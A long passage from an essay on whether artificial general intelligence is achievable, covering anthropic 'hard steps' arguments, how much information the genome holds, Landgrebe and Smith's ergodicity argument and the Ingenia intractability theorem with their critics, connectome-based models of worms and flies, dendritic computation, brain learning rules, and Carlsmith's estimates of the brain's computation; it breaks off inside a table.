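Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that we evolved is very little evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and the timing seems to be slight evidence that it is hard. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took around 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will probably stay habitable for about 5.5 billion in total. Nothing in biology seems to link the typical time for evolving intelligence to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the habitable period. If it were far shorter, we should expect to have evolved much earlier. Carter therefore concluded that it is probably far longer, which would make us very lucky.

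### Crows, octopuses and hard steps

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), other clever animals on Earth still provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Any observer must have intelligent ancestors, but observers could exist on a planet without intelligent animals from separate lineages, such as octopuses.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Suppose that only one planet in a million got from the worm's abilities to Betty's. We would still find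 those abilities among our own ancestors, because we wouldn't be here otherwise, but we would be very unlikely to find them again in crows and octopuses.

This is real evidence, but Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which intelligence could still have been hard to evolve. The lucky step might have happened before the human and octopus lineages split. Their nervous systems have a shared origin, and the worm they both descend from may have carried some obscure gene that made intelligent descendants possible. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages but rely on light-sensitive proteins and control genes that a common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general-purpose one.

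Evolution might also have needed luck to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. No other species has made that step, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was hard, because the first species to make it may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, and every other hominin is extinct.

The timing of evolution puts another limit on how much luck was involved. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson compares hard steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among people who succeed, the time spent on each hard lock and the time left over at the end will all look similar, even if one lock would normally take ten hours and another a million years.

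This gives a simple formula. If all $n$ hard steps happen to fit into the available time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction $f$ of it is

$$P = f^{\,n}.$$

Humans appeared with about a fifth of Earth's habitable time remaining, so $f$ is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is about 21 per cent, the figure Hanson calculated. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and it would be very surprising if more than one happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

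However, the formula limits only the number of hard steps. Each could be arbitrarily difficult, because the million-year lock looks just like the ten-hour one. For engineers, it matters more what the hard steps were. If the lucky event was the origin of life or of complex cells, nobody building a computer has to repeat it. If it was something about neurons, people at least have billions of working examples to study. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't cripple the evolutionary argument, though with SSA the support is moderate at best. I would add that the effect doesn't weaken the case for the route Chalmers calls emulation, because copying a brain doesn't require the luck that evolution needed to produce one.

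### How much information the genome contains

The genome is far too small to list the position of every connection in the brain, so evolution never had to work out each one. That task would look hopeless if people had to do it.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome contains at most 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 800 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least $10^{14}$ synapses. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 37 bits. A plain list of which neuron each synapse leads to would therefore need

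$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

which is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, before anyone has recorded how strong the synapses are. The genome also has to cover the liver and the toenails.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Nine bits are enough to identify one neuron, so a list of all the connections takes about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. A worm, unlike a person, could therefore in principle inherit its wiring connection by connection.

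The human brain must therefore get most of its detail from somewhere else. Some comes from compact rules that apply to many cells at once, such as "connect to nearby neurons of this type". Some comes from experience, and some surely comes from chance. The comparison overstates the gap, because real wiring is mostly local and repetitive, so it could be described much more briefly than in a plain list. The genome is also useless without a cell that can read it. Still, the comparison suggests that people would only have to discover a starting design and rules for learning, and that these could be fairly small. Turing hoped for something similar when he compared a child's brain to a notebook with many blank sheets.

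A small design can still be very hard to find. The thousand-bit program at the start of this section would fit in a few lines of text, but blind guessing would never have found it. Similarly, we can infer from the size of the genome how much information evolution had to store, but not how many failures it took to find that information.

### Rewired ferrets and born hunters

In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues investigated how much the brain's abilities depend on its rules for learning by rewiring newborn ferrets. Nerve fibres from the eye normally lead to a relay station deep in the brain, which passes the signals to the visual cortex. They removed the usual targets of these fibres and cut the input to the relay station for hearing. The fibres from the eye grew into the hearing station instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

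The rewired auditory cortex came to behave much like visual cortex. It developed a map of the visual field, and many of its cells responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in normal visual cortex do. The researchers then tested whether the animals could use it to see. They rewired one half of the brain in some ferrets and trained them, using the normal half, to respond one way to a sound and another way to a light. When a light appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets mostly responded as they would to a light, not a sound.

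This suggests that one kind of tissue, with one set of rules, can learn quite different jobs depending on its input. If so, engineers might have to discover only one such set of rules. But the ferrets are limited evidence. They saw less sharply with the rewired half, and its maps were less orderly than normal ones. The auditory cortex also started out with much the same layers and cell types as the visual cortex, so it was hardly learning from nothing. The result also may not extend to reasoning, which is very different from seeing lines.

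In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the same comparison between genome and wiring to emphasise what animals don't have to learn. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. One species of wild mouse digs long burrows with an escape tunnel while a close relative digs short, simple ones, even when both are raised in laboratory cages. Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies. He called the genome's limited size a "genomic bottleneck" and argued that it forces evolution to keep only simple, general rules for building that wiring. An animal born with such a brain can learn the rest very quickly.

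Sur's results and Zador's argument are largely compatible. The genome is too small to contain everything an adult knows, but 800 megabytes can hold a great deal of useful structure. The disagreement is about what engineers should expect. If the brain's abilities come mostly from a general learning rule, engineers might find that rule and have a machine learn the rest from experience. If they come mostly from structure that accumulated over hundreds of millions of years of selection, comparing a machine's training with a child's upbringing leaves out most of the child's preparation. The machine would then need more data to make up for the missing structure, or its designers would have to build that structure in.

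### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, think that no amount of data would be enough. They argue this in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the argument against its critics. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists and don't think anything nonphysical happens in the brain. They claim that computers can only run mathematical models, and that people will never obtain an adequate model of a human being or of the world humans live in.

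Their central concept is ergodicity. Take a quantity $X$ that changes over time, such as the speed of one molecule in a bottle of still water. You could follow that molecule for a very long time and take the average, or you could average over all the molecules at one moment. The process is ergodic if both methods give the same answer:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

The left side is the average over time for a single case, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible cases. If the limit doesn't exist, or if it differs from $E[X]$ in more than a negligible share of cases, the process is non-ergodic. Your outcome then depends on where you started and what has happened to you since.

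Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so your expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies their wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, which is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, or a loss of about 5 per cent. If a large crowd of people start with \$100 each and play a hundred rounds, the typical player will have about 52 cents, but the average wealth should be about \$13,000 because a few very lucky people hold nearly all the money.

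Machine learning, they argue, rests on a similar mistake. Engineers measure how well a system does on past examples and assume that future cases will come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of situations turning up as often as before. But people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations that the training data didn't represent. Engineers call this difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use distribution shift, and when it happens, a good score in training no longer guarantees good performance.

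The gamble is a strange example because the player's wealth is non-ergodic but the coin never changes. Anyone who watches enough rounds will learn the odds, and can then do well. If you risk only a quarter of your wealth each time, heads multiplies the total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so a typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round. A process can therefore be non-ergodic without any distribution shift, and a learner can cope with such a process. Landgrebe and Smith do warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but that leaves them without an example for the hard part of their case, the step from "non-ergodic" to "impossible to learn".

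The world changes, and nobody can guarantee how a trained system will handle something new, but that doesn't mean it will fail. A good chess program constantly faces positions that have never occurred in any game, and it plays them well because the rules of chess stay the same. A system could handle new situations outside chess too if enough stays the same there, and quite a lot does. Arithmetic and gravity don't change, and people go on wanting roughly the same things. A system could also keep learning after its training ends.

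The bigger problem is that human learners are in the same position. Everything a person knows comes from their own past and, through the genome, from their ancestors' past, and neither guarantees anything about a non-ergodic future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond adequately to such processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If they are right, some physical systems can do it, so non-ergodicity can't be what stops machines. Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something else that brains have and computers must lack.

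They answer that computers have to run a mathematical model, which is not how brains work. They give three objections to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. First, the principle is unproven, and they think modern physics gives it little support because physical models mainly cover artificial or idealised situations. Second, a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of about $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could measure. Third, even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it wouldn't help to predict an open environment.

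The first point is fair but limited. The second applies to one very demanding way of building AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that it doesn't rule out simulation "in principle". So their thesis is about whether people can find a suitable program, although they state it as the claim that AGI is impossible. The third point doesn't take into account what the simulation is for. Your brain also follows only one course of events and can't predict an open environment, but you manage. A simulated person who managed equally well would be generally intelligent.

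William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, raised a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of the book's first edition. He separates the claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics *could*, and finds that the book asserts the second but supports only the first. The book cites eminent physicists who doubted that a breakthrough would come, and it compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion machines, and nobody has derived a similar prohibition on AGI.

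Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much. They expect a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, although human drivers regularly crash. They also ask for a fully detailed model of a particular brain, but human intelligence varies widely and a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range. People themselves manage with very incomplete models of the world, and a balloonist who tried to track every atom in the balloon would fly worse. Rapaport thought the chatbots of 2023 only appeared to understand, and he expected AGI to need other methods as well.

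Landgrebe and Smith partly reply to this in their 2026 essay. They argue that intelligence requires the whole brain, because even small disturbances, such as those caused by drugs, can badly damage a person's thinking. But removing a part from a machine that relies on it is different from designing a machine without that part. A petrol car won't run without its fuel pump, but an electric car doesn't need one. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence also allows other designs, and the effects of disturbing a brain can't settle that question.

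### A proof that learning is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith offer no theorem, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, so that a suitable program exists. They then set out to prove that nobody could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

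A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the input. If a method takes $n^3$ steps on an input of $n$ bits, it takes a million steps on 100 bits. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the same input requires about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second about 40,000 years. Adding ten bits multiplies that time by about a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

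Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She has a source of examples, $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it, and both are strings of bits. In each situation, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like and the rest don't. Her computer has room for a program of at most $K$ bits. Her task is to find a program that fits in this space and beats guesswork. If $p$ is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation, and $q$ is the chance that a random guess would, she needs

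$$p \ge q + \epsilon(n),$$

where $n$ is the length of the situations in bits. The extra term $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every expression of the form $1/n^d$. So if 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to do only slightly better than that.

The other conditions are generous too. Her examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

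The proof links her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a source of examples, each a string of $n$ bits with a yes-or-no label. You are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in a huge family, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

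Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. You could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Feed the puzzle's examples to her method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

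Her method should find a program that beats chance in the "perfect" case, where a good one exists, but not in the "chance" case, where none does. Each step is quick, so the method would give the puzzle a fast solution. Since the puzzle almost certainly has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method can't exist. They call this the Ingenia Theorem and infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

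In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail completely on Hirahara's puzzles. In that case the four steps above, even if mathematically correct, would have no bearing on whether human behaviour can be learned.

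Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. If the situations are photographs, they contain objects with edges and surfaces, unlike random patterns of dots. If the behaviours are chess moves, they follow the rules of chess. The theorem holds if "learning" means learning from *any* source of examples, but then it shows only that some things can't be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

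Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that image recognition is intractable. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to recognise these pictures far better than chance. Success on one fixed collection can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the length of the input. But van Rooij and colleagues use their theorem to predict what real systems can do, and the same prediction would have been wrong for photographs.

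In their article, they apply their conclusion to perception and language as well as to the whole mind, and they say that apparent successes disappear under more rigorous tests. So they might answer that an image classifier doesn't really see as people do, and point to its odd mistakes. But this doesn't help, because their theorem is about doing slightly better than chance, which a classifier can easily do while making plenty of inhuman mistakes.

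One idea for repairing the proof is that people can follow any algorithm they are given, so human behaviour already contains arbitrarily hard examples. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold very little in their heads and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include this written working. Without it, the hard examples may be hard for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages scrambled with a secret random key, but no human could predict them without the key either, so this difficulty has no bearing on whether people could find AGI.

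A repaired proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. No learner is best at everything, but one whose bias suits the task can succeed where a general search would take impractically long. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs well. Zador's foals and spiders are biological examples of built-in bias. Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved learning AGI intractable. He doesn't claim to have proved it tractable, and he accepts that people may never discover a suitable bias.

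Dr. Ingenia's goal also differs from AGI in the sense used here. She has to copy human behaviour from examples of it. A machine could be excellent at mathematics, medicine and learning new jobs while behaving in ways that no human would, and it could learn to do this partly by trial and error, guided by success at the task. Evolution also produced human intelligence without examples of human behaviour to copy.

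## What is and is not known about how the brain computes

Natural selection produced the brain without anyone understanding how it works, but people who want to copy it need to know which neurons connect to which, what each neuron does with the signals it receives, and how experience changes the connections. Neuroscientists have made the most progress on wiring and the least on learning.

### Maps of worms, flies and mice

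A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, after about 15 years of tracing its 302 neurons, mostly by hand, on printed microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that behaves like the worm in more than a few ways.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why the map wasn't enough. The map shows where the synapses are, but gives little information about how strong they are or which chemicals they respond to. In 2023 a team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses. Recording a worm's neurons while it bends and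 crawls is also hard. One of the larger studies recorded about 150 neurons at a time, at fewer than two images a second.

OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, simulates a worm that can crawl, but signals run only from its nervous system to its body, so it can't sense the results of its movements. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds senses and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Real worms also sleep and can learn to avoid a chemical they associate with harm.

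The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, yet its connectome has already been more useful. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of it, with about 127,400 neurons, into a working model. Every neuron in the model follows the same equation:

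$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and $g$ is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level at a rate set by $T$, which is 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time it fires, it raises $g$ in the neurons it excites, or lowers $g$ in the neurons it inhibits, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust only that 0.275. The rest came from the connectome, from earlier studies of flies, and from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

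When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 runs. They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, then tested the predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies. The model picked 11 types, 10 of them correctly, and missed four others. The ten correct picks are more impressive than the overall score, because a model that predicted no extension for every type would have been right about 92 of the 106.

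Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with their experiments, or 84 per cent without the 106 types. One correct prediction was new, that a group of taste neurons researchers had linked to an attraction to salt discourages feeding. But every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the model can't show what happens when a neuron switches off another one that is normally active. It also leaves out hunger and the slower chemical signals that caused problems with the worm. Shiu and colleagues tested it on feeding and grooming, where the path from sense organ to muscle is short, so its success may not extend to behaviour that depends on memory.

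### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for food beside a flickering model of a fly's brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

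The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how Eon made the video. Eon connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, its software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translated it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Controllers that came with the simulated body, already built to walk and groom, then generated the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons outside the brain coordinate these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

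Eon was more careful in its technical post than in its announcement. It admitted that some of the links between brain and body had been chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", and it didn't claim to have proved that wiring alone could reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". One replied that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, "not just cool visuals". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success in response.

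Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as matching what a system does, and an emulation as doing so by reproducing the internal processes responsible. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember or know that it didn't. By this standard, a video of a virtual fly behaving like a real one is weak evidence of an emulation, because many different mechanisms could produce the same behavior.

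### From flies to people

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.2 per cent of its brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons, roughly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's brain has. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for mistakes made by the tracing software. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

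Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain at this level of detail would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about \$16,500 for the worm to about \$100 for a larval zebrafish. At \$100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost \$8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval zebrafish. But the price may well keep falling, and researchers can take as long as they like to image dead tissue.

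Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any living animal at once, and doing so in mammals may remain impossible for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then apply this to larger brains. Without such a method, researchers could have a complete human connectome and still not know how to simulate the brain from it.

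### What a single neuron does

The artificial neuron described earlier adds up its inputs and puts the total through a simple function. Real neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, branches that can do some processing before the signals reach the cell body. In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated the resulting computation is.

"Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" describes training an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex. The researchers fed the model cell random patterns of signals at its many synapses and recorded its voltage and when it fired. They then trained the network to predict both from the same inputs. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each imitated the cell well. When they removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the model cell, a network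 with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) lists the scores from an earlier version of the study. The network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. For firing, it scored 0.991, which is the chance that it rated a random millisecond when the cell fired as a more likely time for firing than a random millisecond when the cell didn't. This is very good, but a cell that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, and on average the network would still rank about nine of these above the one when the cell fired. Many of the nine may be only a millisecond or two away from it.

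The size of the network used to model a neuron depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the cell, so we can't conclude that a neuron "is" a seven-layer network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of the same question, points out that the performance of Beniaguev's networks had nearly levelled off by four layers. Its own four-layer network has 31 million parameters, compared with 9.2 million for Beniaguev's seven-layer network, mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

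It also depends on what the network has to predict. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a similar neuron's average firing rate. This simpler description may be enough if brains mostly use average rates, but not if they rely on the exact timing of each signal. Neuroscientists still argue about this. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many cases but not all.

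Both studies imitated a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how accurate such models are under natural conditions, because researchers can't record or control all of a living neuron's synapses at once. There is more direct evidence that dendrites matter. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single standard artificial neuron can't do this. Suppose it fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, where each input is 0 or 1. To stay silent without input, it needs $b \le 0$. To respond to each input alone, it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives

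$$w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0,$$

so it must also fire when both inputs are on. An artificial network can easily get round this with a few extra neurons. Complicated cells therefore don't stop a computer from doing what a brain does, though they may make it much more expensive.

### How the brain learns

Engineers usually calculate the slopes for gradient descent by a method called backpropagation. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does exactly this. The difficulty shows up even in a chain of two neurons. The first receives an input $x$ through a synapse of strength $u$ and sends out $h = f(ux)$. The second receives this through a synapse of strength $w$ and gives the output $y = wh$. If the right answer is $t$ and the loss is $L = \tfrac12 (y-t)^2$, then

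$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (y-t)\,w\,f'(ux)\,x.$$

To adjust $w$, the second neuron needs the error, $y-t$, and the signal that has just arrived. To adjust $u$, the first neuron also needs $w$, the strength of a synapse on a different cell. A computer can look this number up, but a neuron has no obvious way to do so. Signals normally travel one way along the fibre between two neurons, so the brain would need return connections whose strengths kept matching the forward ones as learning changed them. Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of times. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic for reasons like these.

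Researchers have since found several ways to avoid parts of the problem. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the return connections don't have to match. They replaced $w$ in the second formula with a fixed random number, and the network still learned simple tasks because the forward connections gradually aligned with the random ones. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that methods of this kind did much worse than backpropagation on the ImageNet photographs.

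In another proposal, predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and synapses change to reduce the difference. Each synapse uses only information available nearby, and under certain conditions the changes come close to those that backpropagation would make. Other researchers suggest that neurons receive information about errors on separate dendrites, or signal it by firing in rapid bursts. The brain also uses dopamine to broadcast information about rewards. Learning from this broadcast doesn't require an exact error at every synapse, but the broadcast doesn't contain information about what each of trillions of synapses contributed, so learning by this method alone would be very slow.

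A simpler rule that adjusts one neuron at a time has had some success. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, applied it to a detailed model of a cortical neuron, which learned to sort patterns about as well as the usual abstract neuron. However, the rule uses only the neuron's own error, so it doesn't explain how the right changes are determined for neurons deeper in a network.

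Nobody has shown which of these methods the brain uses, if any. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a synapse in a dish by making the neurons on either side fire in quick succession, but Carlsmith cites a review that found only limited direct evidence of the same rule in living brains. This matters for emulation because a perfect copy of someone's synapses without the rule for changing them might hold a conversation, but it couldn't learn a new job and so wouldn't be AGI.

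### Neuroscience on a microchip

Better data might not be enough to explain the brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the 6502 microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation of all its roughly 3,500 transistors that could run games such as *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They could record and change any part of the simulated chip, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

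Jonas and Kording removed transistors from the microprocessor one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to small areas of the brain. Removing any one of certain transistors stopped only one game, *Donkey Kong*, from starting. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to the game, such as part of an addition it happens to need, so it would be misleading to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the transistors' activity and for signs that one part of the chip influenced another. They found plenty of structure, but in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they conclude that the methods "do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the microprocessor".

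These methods might work better on brains than on microprocessors. Brains survive the loss of individual cells, for example, and different regions do recognisably different things. The study still gives a reason to doubt that recording more of the brain will alone lead researchers to understand it.

But the simulated chip played the games correctly the whole time. The simulation's makers had copied the wiring from photographs of a real chip, and they knew what a transistor does. So you can emulate a system without working out its overall organisation if you know its wiring and how its parts behave. Researchers don't know either of these things for the human brain.

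Turing gave a simpler example in 1950 of how hard it is to infer a program from its behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried. Collecting every output, at two seconds each, would take over 600 million years.

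Turing was answering people who argued that humans can't be machines because no set of laws describes everything they do. He replied that failing to find such laws doesn't show there are none, since his own program followed exact rules that nobody could have found by watching it. Brains are in one respect easier to study, because scientists can look inside them, but his reply applies equally well to the argument that the brain can't be a mechanism because neuroscientists haven't worked out how it operates.

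### How much computation would match a brain

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. His main method is to count signals arriving at synapses:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The first range is the number of synapses, and the second is the number of signals that arrive at each one per second. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for them all to do this. According to one study that Carlsmith uses, if neurons in the cortex fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The third range is the number of operations needed for each signal. One is enough to add the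 strength of a synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, and a hundred allows for more complicated effects. Carlsmith thinks the same total could plausibly cover learning and the processing that determines whether each neuron fires.

He considers it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, given the right program, and less than 10 per cent likely that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. He stresses that these are rough guesses in an unsettled science. The estimates also leave out memory. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a simplified mouse brain needs only about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can provide, but also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip has.

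A lifetime of thinking takes more. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s a 30-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ over Carlsmith's main range. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, nearly forty times the central estimate for a person. The research organisation Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, which is above the whole range.

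If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and a model like Grok 4 still isn't AGI, the reason can't simply be that it had less computation than a person. People might start with a better design or learn more from each experience. The comparison also counts a person's computation only from birth, so it leaves out the computation needed to find the brain's starting design.

The estimate could also be far too low, especially if single neurons compute as much as Beniaguev's results suggest. His seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. Each parameter takes about two operations per run, and the network has to run a thousand times a second to keep up with the cell, so modelling one neuron takes about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. Modelling 86 billion neurons would take about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, more than a million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The table uses Carlsmith's rounded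 figures for several ways of modelling a neuron and assumes $10^{11}$ neurons. The first two rows don't include the computation needed for synapses.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a brain | FLOP over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit like those in the fly model | about $10^4$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ |
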